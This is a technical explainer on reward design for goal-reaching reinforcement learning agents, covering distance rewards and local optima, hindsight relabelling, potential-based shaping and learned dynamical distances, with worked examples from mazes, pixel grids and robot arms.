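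Toggling ten different random pixels raises the distance from 20 to about 27.6 on average, so early in training the agent does best by leaving the grid blank. Toggling lowers the distance on average only once the agent is about 7.5 times as likely to toggle a pixel that belongs to the picture as one that doesn't. The agent needs to practice toggling to learn that distinction, but the reward discourages it from doing so.

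Trott and colleagues put "local optima" in quotation marks here, with some reason, since a policy would improve immediately if it toggled slightly more often on only the right pixels. But a network at the start of training responds to right and wrong pixels in much the same way, so the easiest improvement is to toggle less everywhere.

They ran each method five times:

| Method | Reward | Result |
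|---|---|---|
| PPO | Distance at the end | No progress |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | Paired distance at the end | Learned the task |
| PPO with curiosity | Sparse | Failed |
| Deep Q-learning | Distance at the end | Never learned |
| Deep Q-learning | Distance at every step | Learned gradually |
| Hindsight relabelling | Sparse | Learned quickly |

Deep Q-learning estimates the return from each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In these runs it also took a random action with probability 0.2, so it could never stop toggling completely. These random actions can't fully explain its success, because it failed when the reward came only at the end. Trott and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a reward at every step shows immediately whether a toggle helped.

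Sibling Rivalry, which uses the final state of a paired rollout as an anti-goal, takes a simple form on this grid. Pixels that the sibling got right add nothing to a rollout's score, because the distance to the goal and the distance to the sibling cancel there. On each pixel that the sibling got wrong, the rollout gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for repeating the error. A blank sibling is right about all 149 pixels that should stay off. Lighting one of those by mistake therefore costs nothing, while each correct toggle is worth 2. For the goal with 20 lit pixels, the average scores are:

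| Rollout | Plain distance reward | Paired with a blank sibling | Paired with a sibling that made ten random toggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toggles | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| Ten random toggles | −27.6 | −17.6 | −8.8 |

Even random toggling now scores higher than doing nothing, whichever sibling the rollout is paired with. This may be why the method worked best here with every rollout included, unlike in the point maze.

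Trott and colleagues also built a three-dimensional version in Minecraft. The agent has 100 steps to copy a square structure of up to 34 blocks in an arena of 11 by 11 by 3 cells, and the distance is the number of cells that differ from the goal. Fewer than one cell in ten belongs to the structure, and a block must be of the right material as well as in the right cell. With the plain distance reward, the agent learned within roughly 1,000 episodes never to place a block. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build accurately and often matched the goal exactly. The experiment was too resource-intensive for a detailed comparison with other methods.

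### Learning from the wrong outcome

Hindsight relabelling was the quickest remedy on the pixel grid, and it uses no distance reward at all. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduce it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had stood farther to the right, and the player can learn from that. For an agent, the method works as follows:

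1. Run the policy towards a goal and store every step with its reward, which is −1 until the agent reaches the goal and 0 once it has.
2. Choose a state that the agent reached in that episode, such as the last one. Store the same steps again with that state as the goal, and recompute the rewards.
3. Train the policy on both versions.

The second version is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, not what those actions do. The method needs an off-policy algorithm because the agent wasn't pursuing the substituted goal when it acted. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results by relabelling each step with four or eight states from later in the same episode.

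The first test used a row of $n$ bits, in which each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target row. Deep Q-learning solved the task for up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling.

A distance reward also solves this bit-flipping task, although it failed with PPO on the pixel grid. The starting positions probably explain much of the difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose both the starting row and the target at random, so about half the bits were wrong at the start and a random flip was as likely to fix a bit as to spoil one. On the pixel grid, most pixels are already right at the start.

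### Distance rewards on a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper on three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. They used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an off-policy method for continuous movements. With the binary reward, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and a bonus for visiting rare states brought some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

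They next replaced the binary reward with distance rewards of the form

$$r=\lambda\,|g-s_{\text{object}}|^{p}-|g-s'_{\text{object}}|^{p}$$

where $g$ is the target and $s_{\text{object}}$ and $s'_{\text{object}}$ are the object's positions before and after the action. With $\lambda=0$, the agent pays for the remaining distance at every step. With $\lambda=1$, it earns any reduction and forfeits any increase. The exponent $p$ determines how strongly large distances count.

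DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version of this reward, with or without relabelling. The best version used $\lambda=0$ and $p=2$, which makes the reward the negative squared distance. Rescaling the rewards, capping large distances and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object didn't help.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward differs greatly from the measure of success, which depends only on whether the object is near enough to the target at the end. The reward also penalizes moving the box the wrong way, which can discourage exploration. In some of their runs, the arm learned not to touch the box.

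A little geometry supports the second reason. Let $x$ be the vector from the target to the box, and suppose a clumsy push moves the box by $e$ in a random direction. On average, the new squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x+e|^2=|x|^2+|e|^2$$

so any random push raises it. For a box 20 cm from its target, a random 5 cm push raises the squared distance from 400 to 425 on average. This is a much weaker bias than on the pixel grid, as only about 54% of such pushes leave the box farther away. But with $\lambda=0$ the agent goes on paying for a misplaced box at every remaining step. The reward also stays the same, whatever the gripper does, until the gripper touches the box. It therefore gives the arm no guidance towards the box and a slight reason to leave it alone.

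A larger comparison the following year qualified this result. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained DDPG with and without relabelling, on sparse rewards and on dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps and include distance rewards. They used four tasks with the same type of arm and four groups of tasks with a simulated human-like hand. The arm had to bring the object within 5 cm of its target. The hand had to turn a block to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of its target angle, and in the hardest version also place it within 1 cm of its target position. They ran each configuration five times, for 4.75 million time steps on the easier tasks and 38 million on the rest.

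All four configurations learned to move the empty gripper to a target, a task with no object to knock out of place. On the other arm tasks, relabelling with a sparse reward did best, but agents also learned using relabelling with a dense reward. Without relabelling, agents usually learned more easily from the dense reward. On the hand tasks, plain DDPG often learned nothing, and relabelling worked significantly better with the sparse reward.

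So distance rewards no longer failed outright. The second study used networks four times as wide and a slightly different pick-and-place task, and either could have contributed to the change. Plappert and colleagues give two reasons why sparse rewards still performed better with relabelling. First, the critic is easier to learn, because it only has to separate success from failure, not approximate a complicated function of positions and rotations. Second, a dense reward favours a particular strategy. It may be best to grasp an object firmly before turning it, but the dense reward encourages the hand to start turning it at once.

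### The case for paying only for success

With a binary reward, a push in the wrong direction is penalized no more than standing still. Relabelling then makes the push useful, because it shows the agent how to move the box to wherever it ended up. The designer also has less to specify. According to OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation*, a dense reward for stacking blocks would have to account for the arm's distance from the block, its angle of approach, whether the block has left the ground and how far the block is from its destination. OpenAI's researchers had spent months failing to train pick-and-place with conventional methods before they developed relabelling. When they released the arm and hand tasks in *Ingredients for robotics research*, they included dense rewards but encouraged everyone to use the sparse ones.

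But with relabelling, the agent can only learn from places it has already reached. In the two corridors, a rollout that ends at (5,0) becomes a successful example of how to reach (5,0). An agent could learn to reach every point in the lower corridor this way and still have no evidence that the route to (0,2) begins with ten steps to the right. Trott and colleagues attribute the method's poor results in their mazes to this kind of failure to generalize.

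The arm tasks had the same problem in a milder form. If the gripper never touches the box, relabelling produces a goal that was already satisfied at the start, so the arm learns nothing about moving the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues first got pick-and-place to work by starting half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table, where pushing alone sometimes succeeded. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) kept every target in the air and never started an episode with the box in the gripper. Under those conditions, relabelling without demonstrations failed every time.

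*Solving the Real Robot Challenge using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how a team in a robotics competition that year combined sparse and dense rewards. The robot was slow to learn to lift a cube with relabelling, so the team added a dense reward for the cube's height. They kept the sparse reward, with relabelling, for its horizontal position.

Relabelling can also mislead an agent when outcomes depend on luck. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight, the action always looks like a perfect way to reach the state where the agent landed. They had not seen this cause trouble in practice.

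On harder arm tasks, an agent can fail with either a sparse or a dense reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated arm one difficult goal per task, such as putting a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. A random policy had no successes in 600,000 episodes of each task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another off-policy method, rarely reached the goals, whether it used a sparse reward, relabelling or a dense reward written for each task. When they checked their implementation, they found that SAC's reward did rise during training, so with the dense reward the agent was getting better at collecting reward while still failing at the task.

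Liu and colleagues' own method learned from experience which future states were likely to follow each action, without receiving any reward. It first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 attempts on the box task and 15,900 on the peg task. They say they don't fully understand why it explores so well.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons show that dense rewards still help where distance is a good guide, so they don't support a general rule that sparse rewards are better. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) found that an existing method did worse than the paper's own on two tasks in which an arm only had to reach a point. Switching from a sparse reward to the negative straight-line distance made that gap 3.6 times smaller. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that PPO can learn a simulated manipulation task with a carefully shaped dense reward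 and fail at the same task with a sparse one. Guidance from an already trained policy improved PPO's sparse-reward results on all six tasks tested.

Outside manipulation, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to align crystals. A sparse reward slowed training, but the agent eventually performed as well as it did with a dense reward.

Picking up objects remains a hard case for dense rewards. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, tested several ways of exploring on both kinds of reward, though they left out relabelling. These are the average returns on their pick task:

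| Method | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.07 | 11.01 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| SAC with random noise added to the reward | 19.01 | 48.47 |
| PPO with random noise added to the reward | 21.90 | 45.37 |
| Bonus for novel states | 24.50 | 43.16 |

The two columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. In the dense column, random noise that faded out during training was enough to get both SAC and PPO unstuck. Because the noise contains no information about the task, a much better policy must already have been available under the dense reward, and the plain versions failed to find it. This was a failure of exploration, with no sign that the reward had made idleness the best policy.

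None of these studies repeats the 2018 four-way comparison, so they don't overturn its result for relabelling on the arm tasks. Researchers still use relabelling with sparse rewards on the same tasks, but *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) had to modify it for tasks in which the arm moves objects.

Other recent work keeps a sparse reward for success but gives the agent a better start. *DenseReward* (2026) began with a robot policy already trained on demonstrations, then added a learned measure of progress to the sparse reward. This worked as well as or better than the sparse reward alone.

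*Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026) trains robots that walk and handle objects. It describes learning from a sparse reward alone as intractable without specially designed exploration, and it also starts from demonstrations.

Even this sparse reward needed an extra term, a penalty of 200 for falling. The robot loses 1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so an endless failed attempt totals −100 at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. If a fall ended the episode without a penalty, a robot that couldn't yet do the task would score better by falling early.

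## The bicycle and the G-shaped maze: paying for progress

A reward for progress fails badly if it rewards the agent for approaching the goal without penalizing it for moving away. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Their first experiments used such a reward, and the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

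The agent had found that it could keep earning reward by riding in circles. If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer and then about 100 metres back. The agent gets a reward for the approach but no penalty for the retreat. Ten laps therefore earn about as much as riding straight to a goal a kilometre away, and the agent can keep circling after that.

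In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal. Each move along the row earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 for every forward move along the row, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than the 100 at the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, a round trip earns −2, the same as with the original rewards.

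### The potential and the theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following payment to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ steps, the discounted payments cancel in sequence:

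$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the two ends of the path remain. If the agent continues forever with $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s)$$

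The best policies therefore stay the best, and a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal. This is true even when outcomes are random, because the cancellation holds along every possible path.

The theorem assumes a finite set of states. Without discounting, it also requires every policy to eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward. This excludes the two corridors with $\gamma=1$ and no time limit, since an agent there can stand still forever.

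Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any added reward that doesn't have this form, such as the one-sided bicycle reward, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task's dynamics and rewards.

### Earning money by standing still

The obvious potential for a goal-reaching task is minus the distance to the goal, $\Phi(s)=-d(s,g)$. The payment for a move becomes $d(s,g)-\gamma\,d(s',g)$. An agent that stays where it is receives

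$$(1-\gamma)\,d(s,g)$$

at every step, which is positive and increases with distance. With $\gamma=0.99$, standing still at (0,0) in the two corridors pays 0.02 per step. Standing still at (10,0), at the far end, pays 0.102. This looks like the bicycle's mistake again, with a better wage for an agent that idles farther from its goal.

The agent has already paid for that wage on the way there. These are the discounted payments over an infinite run:

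| Behaviour | While walking | After stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still at (0,0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Walk to (10,0) and stay | −7.22 | 9.22 | 2 |
| Walk to the goal at (0,2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every behaviour earns 2, the distance at the start. An agent gains nothing by looping, because returning to the same spot after $k$ steps earns exactly as much as standing there for $k$ steps. So the potential alone doesn't make any policy better than another. The designer still needs a reward for the task, such as 1 on arrival. Discounted over the walk, that reward is worth 0.81 at the start, which makes going to the goal the best policy.

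The cancellation depends on the factor $\gamma$ in the formula. Designers often pay the plain change in distance, $d(s,g)-d(s',g)$, and let the learner discount the rewards afterwards. If the agent reaches the goal and stays there, or goes on forever somewhere else, its return is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(d_t-d_{t+1})=d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$. Apart from the constant $d_0$, this is a charge for distance at every step, the kind of reward that can make standing still the best policy.

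The size of the distortion depends on how many steps the route takes. In the two corridors with $\gamma=0.99$, walking to the goal in 22 steps returns +0.87 and standing still returns 0. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, the same route takes 220 steps and returns about −2.8, because the rewards for the way back now come long after the penalties for the detour and are discounted more heavily.

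### When the episode stops early

Most training episodes have a time limit, so they end before the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends.

His example has two final states, $g_1$ with a reward of 0 and $g_2$ with a reward of 100, so the agent should choose $g_2$. But the designer gives $g_1$ a potential of 1,000 and $g_2$ a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for entering $g_1$ and $100+10\gamma$ for entering $g_2$. For any $\gamma$ above $10/99$, about 0.10, it receives more for entering $g_1$.

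Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last move. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the states just before the two goals can have the same misleading potentials, which moves the problem back one step. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends does work. This includes a state where the episode runs out of time, although that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

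With minus distance as the potential, the goal already has a potential of zero, so the leftover appears only when the agent runs out of time. In the two corridors, take episodes of 50 steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 on arrival. An agent that stands still gets a return of 0.79, one that reaches the goal gets 2.81, and one that a fault strands at (10,0) gets −4.17. The walk is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 71% of the time. If the final potential is set to zero, standing still and getting stranded both return 2, so any chance of success makes the walk worthwhile.

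The correction gives the agent a reward on the last step equal to its current distance from the goal, so a stranded agent receives five times as much as an idle one. This offsets the penalties the stranded agent received as it moved away from the goal.

### What an unchanged best policy doesn't help with

A reviewer of Trott and colleagues' paper suggested rewarding increments of progress because penalizing distance at every step can change the best policy. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will find it, as the equation for the shaped value shows.

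If shaping in its exact form shifts every policy's return by the same constant, it neither adds nor removes local optima. A return surface that was nearly flat under the sparse reward stays nearly flat. In the 50-step corridor episodes, rewarding progress created a local optimum because of the potential left over at the end.

Shaping still affects learning because the learner has to estimate these returns from a limited number of attempts, and its critic's initial estimates don't include refunds that arrive many steps later. At (0,0), the immediate shaping reward is 0.02 for standing still and −0.21 for the first step to the right. Early updates therefore favour standing still, even though both choices have the same shaping total in the long run. If the potential rose along the route, this early reliance on immediate rewards would help the learner.

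### The G-shaped maze

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, give the example of a person in New York who wants to reach Paris and is penalized for distance from it. The easternmost corner of the room is a local optimum, and the subway to the airport may well start by heading away from Paris. To address this, they propose a hierarchical agent called SOL. A controller chooses among several low-level policies, called options, and decides how many steps the chosen option runs, up to 128. Each option learns from its own reward, while the controller learns from the task's reward.

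Henaff and colleagues first tried agents without a hierarchy, which they call flat, on the standard *Point Maze* layouts. Given enough training, flat agents largely solved all of them, including the U-shaped one, so the researchers built a harder, G-shaped layout. The agent starts close to the goal but is separated from it by a wall, and has to move away before it can approach. The reward is the change in straight-line distance to the goal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. The researchers describe the resulting local optimum as difficult to escape.

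SOL had five options in this maze. Four had rewards for velocity in the positive and negative $x$ and $y$ directions, and one had the task's own reward. The comparison included two flat agents trained with a version of PPO, one of which received the option rewards in addition to the task reward. It also included two hierarchical methods that learned from the task reward alone. The plotted results cover ten runs per method.

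| Agent | U-shaped maze | G-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, task reward | High success | 0% |
| Flat, task and option rewards | High success | 0% |
| HiPPO, a hierarchical form of PPO | High success | 0% |
| Multiple Option-Critic, hierarchical | High success | 0% |
| SOL | High success | About 70% |

Neither hierarchy nor extra reward was enough on its own. SOL probably succeeded because its options keep the agent moving in directions that the distance reward discourages. An option rewarded for moving right keeps moving right even as the distance to the goal grows, so the controller can discover where that path leads. A flat agent has to add all its rewards into one number, so equal rewards for moving left and right cancel.

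The four direction rewards also suit a maze made of straight corridors. Henaff and colleagues tested SOL with options whose rewards it learned itself, but on two small dungeon games rather than the G-shaped maze. This version learned more slowly but ended at a similar level.

It isn't clear which fault kept the flat agents at zero. Henaff and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.99$ but describe the reward as the plain change in distance, without the factor $\gamma$. If the route takes hundreds of steps, as in the slower version of the two corridors, standing still may have earned the flat agents more discounted reward than reaching the goal. If the route is short enough, they failed to find a policy that would have earned more. Steering the agent round the maze by hand and adding up its discounted reward would show which explanation is right.

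SOL's controller may partly avoid the discounting problem. In the published code, it receives the undiscounted sum of the task reward collected while each option runs, and the discount applies once per decision. If every decision lasted ten steps, a 220-step walk would take 22 decisions, and its return in the two corridors would be +0.87 instead of −2.8. HiPPO ran in the same framework and still failed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

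The start and goal were also fixed in the G-shaped maze. In the standard mazes they are normally redrawn, so the agent gets some easy starts near its goal. The new layout and the fixed positions both make the task harder, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Rewards for progress caused trouble outside the mazes too. In one of the dungeon games, the agent must fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal when its health runs low. Flat agents stopped improving at about five kills, even when they earned reward for changes in health as well as kills. SOL, with one option for fighting and one for healing, did much better. In the full game of NetHack, adding the health reward to a flat agent didn't help either. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the health reward discouraged fighting and exploring, because fighting lowers health.

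### What makes a potential good

The best possible potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return from each state under the best policy. Setting $\Phi=V^*$ makes the optimal shaped value zero everywhere. The learner no longer needs to look ahead, because the expected immediate shaped reward is zero for a correct move and negative for a wrong one.

In the two corridors, suppose each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, so that $V^*$ is minus the route distance. The remainder $V^*-\Phi$ is what a learner still has to work out for itself:

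| Position | No potential | Minus straight-line distance | Minus route distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −22 | −20 | 0 |
| (5,0) | −17 | −11.6 | 0 |
| (10,0) | −12 | −1.8 | 0 |
| (5,2) | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The straight-line potential is perfect in the upper corridor. In the lower corridor, the remainder changes by 18.2 between (0,0) and (10,0), compared with 10 without a potential, because the learner has to correct the potential's error as well as learn the value of walking right.

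Ng and colleagues tested potentials in a setting where distance was a much better guide. Their agent had to cross an open grid from one corner to the other, at a cost of 1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the optimal value as

$$\Phi_0(s)=-\frac{\text{grid distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

and tried both this potential and half of it. Both sped up learning, so a potential doesn't have to be the right size to help.

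They also tried a grid in which the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal would have been a poor guide there, since the agent might have to walk away from the goal to fetch the next flag. Their potential instead counted the flags already collected:

$$\Phi_0(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal without detouring for flags. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$. Using this potential also sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate sped it up further.

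In Q-learning with a separate entry for every state and action, a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ makes the same corrections as an unshaped learner that starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. The potential $\Phi$ is therefore a first guess at the values, and experience can overwrite it.

The task's own reward determines whether a wrong initial guess does harm. If the reward is −1 per step, a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal is too optimistic behind a wall. The initial guess at (0,0) is −2, as if the goal were 2 steps away, and every bump into the wall lowers that estimate until the agent tries something else. If the task rewards only success, the same potential is too pessimistic, because the true value of every state is at least zero. Standing still at (0,0) then raises the estimate for that action slightly, so an agent that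 always picks the action with the highest estimate keeps standing still.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, study this dependence on initial estimates and external rewards, and propose shifting the potential by a constant. A shift of $c$ lowers the shaping reward for every transition between non-final states by $(1-\gamma)c$, so it doesn't change which of those states the potential favours. But it can make standing still look worse than an action the agent hasn't tried.

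R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, explores by assuming that anything it hasn't tried enough is highly rewarding. Grześ cites a result that shaping preserves this optimistic exploration if the potential is never lower than the optimal value. If each unit step has a reward of −1, the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal meets that condition in any maze, because the straight line is never longer than the route. So a potential that traps a policy-gradient agent can be acceptable for R-max.

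*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) examines what happens when a learner relies more heavily on an imperfect guess. The method adds $(1-\lambda)\gamma h(s')$ to the reward, where $h$ is the guessed value, and lowers the discount factor to $\lambda\gamma$. At $\lambda=1$ the task is unchanged, while at $\lambda=0$ the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. Lowering $\lambda$ shortens the horizon, which makes learning easier, but errors in the guess can then change the best policy. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. If the guess is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and $\lambda=0$, an agent at (0,0) would stay there.

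*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta et al., 2022) gives conditions under which a good guess at the true values provably reduces the experience a learner needs. The learner explores using bonuses for actions it has rarely tried. If the guess is within a known factor of the true values, the learner can rule out parts of the state space without exploring them thoroughly. The saving depends on how closely the guess matches the true values, and a distance that ignores walls can be badly wrong where the agent needs guidance.

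Even a reasonable potential may bring only a small gain. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most earlier tests were run on grid worlds or other simple systems, and uses a simulated humanoid robot to compare rewarding improvement with rewarding the current state directly. Rewarding improvement made learning only slightly faster, but it was less sensitive to how heavily the designer weighted each term, which made the rewards easier to tune.

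A designer who knew $V^*$ wouldn't need to train the agent. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out this circularity and instead uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. When each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, this estimate is also a learned distance, since it is the negative of the predicted number of steps remaining. Early in training, the agent hasn't found the way round the wall, so its estimate can't reflect that route. The potential can spread what the agent has learned about the end of the route back towards the start, but the agent needs some other form of exploration to reach the goal the first time.

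## The valve-turning hand: rewards from learned step counts

An agent can start learning distances before it reaches its goal, because each rollout records how many steps lie between the states it visited. If a robot hand was in one position at step 12 and another at step 30, the second was 18 steps from the first in that rollout. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a network to predict these step counts and used the negative of the prediction as a reward.

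Their dynamical distance is the average number of steps between two states in the rollouts that visit both, in that order:

$$d^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,j-i\ \big|\ s_i=s,\ s_j=s',\ j\ge i\,\big]$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and store the rollout.
2. Draw pairs of states from recent rollouts and train the network to predict $j-i$ for each pair, by minimizing the squared error.
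3. Choose a goal $g$ from the states in recent rollouts.
4. Train the policy with SAC, paying it $-d(s,g)$ at every step.

Suppose the agent in the two corridors already has a policy that walks the shortest route from (0,0) to the goal at (0,2). The network then learns that the start is 22 steps from the goal. The resulting penalty is the same as with a hand-computed route distance, 231 in total for walking to the goal against 22 per step for standing still. The designer doesn't need to know the way round the wall, as long as some rollouts have found it.

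### Ten choices by a person

The main test used a real robot hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. In the harder version, it worked from 32-by-32-pixel camera images, and a person set its goals without supplying a picture of the finished turn. Every 10,000 steps, the person looked at the final images of the ten latest rollouts, along with the previous goal, and picked the one closest to the desired result as the new goal.

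The person made ten such choices, all in the first four hours, and the hand learned the turn in eight hours. Hartikainen and colleagues report that their method performed about as well as SAC trained on a hand-designed reward. It also matched an earlier method that needed 20 example images of the finished turn.

This saves an impressive amount of effort, but we learn little from it about escaping local optima. The person moved the goal forward in stages, and the hand had already reached each new goal before it was set. The network therefore had to be accurate only for positions the hand had practised, while the person chose the overall direction.

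In a simulated version of the task, Hartikainen and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

| Reward or objective | Learning from positions | Learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, summed over the rollout | Learned | Learned |
| Learned distance, minimized greedily | Failed | Failed |
| Distance learned by temporal differences | Failed | Failed |
| −1 per step, with hindsight relabelling | Learned | Failed |

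The greedy version treats the distance as a finished estimate of value and only minimizes it, without adding up what comes later. Temporal-difference learning, the third row, estimates a state's distance as one step plus the estimated distance from the next state, so it doesn't need data from a whole trip.

*Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) gives one reason why the third row is difficult. If the agent gets a reward of -1 per step and can't reach a goal, the true distance is infinite, which an ordinary network can't output. Capping the estimates avoids this problem, but the networks were still hard to train. The paper had more success sorting distances into bins. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) likewise replaced regression on step counts with classification into bins.

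Later evidence mostly supports the advantage of plain regression. According to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), methods based on observed step counts often do better than their Q-learning counterparts, although they estimate the behaviour distance rather than the optimal one. Q-learning compounds errors from step to step, and it is unclear whether this hurts performance more than estimating the behaviour distance does.

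Hartikainen and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots using 100 choices, made automatically by picking the state farthest along in the desired direction. On all but one task, their agents learned faster and performed better than those of an earlier preference-based method that received 750 choices. Part of the gap in speed is probably due to the earlier method's use of an on-policy learning algorithm.

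### Failed attempts drop out of the average

Dynamical distance averages only over rollouts that reach the second state, so failed attempts don't affect it.

Hartikainen and colleagues use two routes to a goal to illustrate the problem. The risky route passes through a single intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise falls into a trap it can't leave. The safe route passes through two intermediate states and always succeeds. The measured distance is 2 steps for the risky route and 3 for the safe one, whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.001, because only successful attempts contain both the start and the goal. An agent that greedily minimizes this distance always takes the risky route.

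Akella (2023) calculates the loss from such a choice in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. In this version, the risky action reaches the goal in one step with probability $p$, the safe action always takes two steps, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step until it arrives. With $p=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the expected discounted penalty is 90.1 for the risky action and 1.99 for the safe one, although their learned distances are 1 and 2. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss from choosing the risky action grows without limit for any $p$ below 1.

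Akella proposes estimating the probability of reaching the goal after each number of steps, because a probability of zero is easier to represent than an infinite distance. In his experiments, this method solved all the tasks, while policies that used the regressed distance as their value estimate failed at almost all of them. This is evidence against using the distance greedily, which Hartikainen and colleagues had also found to fail. It doesn't test their remedy, which is to penalize the agent for its distance at every step and minimize the total penalty.

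The remedy works if the trap looks far from the goal. Say the network predicts $D$ steps from the trap, and the agent sits there for the $N$ steps that remain. Leaving out the charge at the start, which both routes share, and ignoring discounting, the totals are

$$\text{safe: } 2+1=3\qquad\quad\text{risky: } 1+(1-p)\,D\,N$$

With $D=3$ and $N=10$, summing makes the agent prefer the safer route unless the risky one succeeds more than 93% of the time.

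No rollout goes from the trap to the goal, so the network has no step count from which to learn $D$, and its prediction there is a guess. The formal argument in the paper's appendix doesn't resolve this, because it sets the cost in terminal states to zero and assumes that the agent always reaches the goal. With $D=0$, the risky route has a cost of 1 and the safe route a cost of 3, so the agent takes the risky route at any $p$.

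The appendix does establish an aversion to long delays. A trip of $T$ steps incurs a total penalty of $T+(T-1)+\dots+1=T(T+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of the trip's length. A route that takes 2 steps half the time and 20 steps otherwise averages 11 steps, but its average penalty is 106.5, compared with 66 for a route that always takes 11 steps. The agent would prefer even a route that always takes 14 steps, which has a penalty of 105.

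None of this explains why the greedy version failed on the simulated valve, because Hartikainen and colleagues ran their simulations in deterministic environments, where no action carries a risk. They write that they do not fully understand the failure. One possible reason is that the true distances of neighbouring states differ by only about one step, and the network's errors can easily hide such a small difference. Over a whole rollout the differences add up. In the corridors, one step to the right changes the distance from 22 to 21, but over 22 steps the distances sum to 484 if the agent stands still and 231 if it walks.

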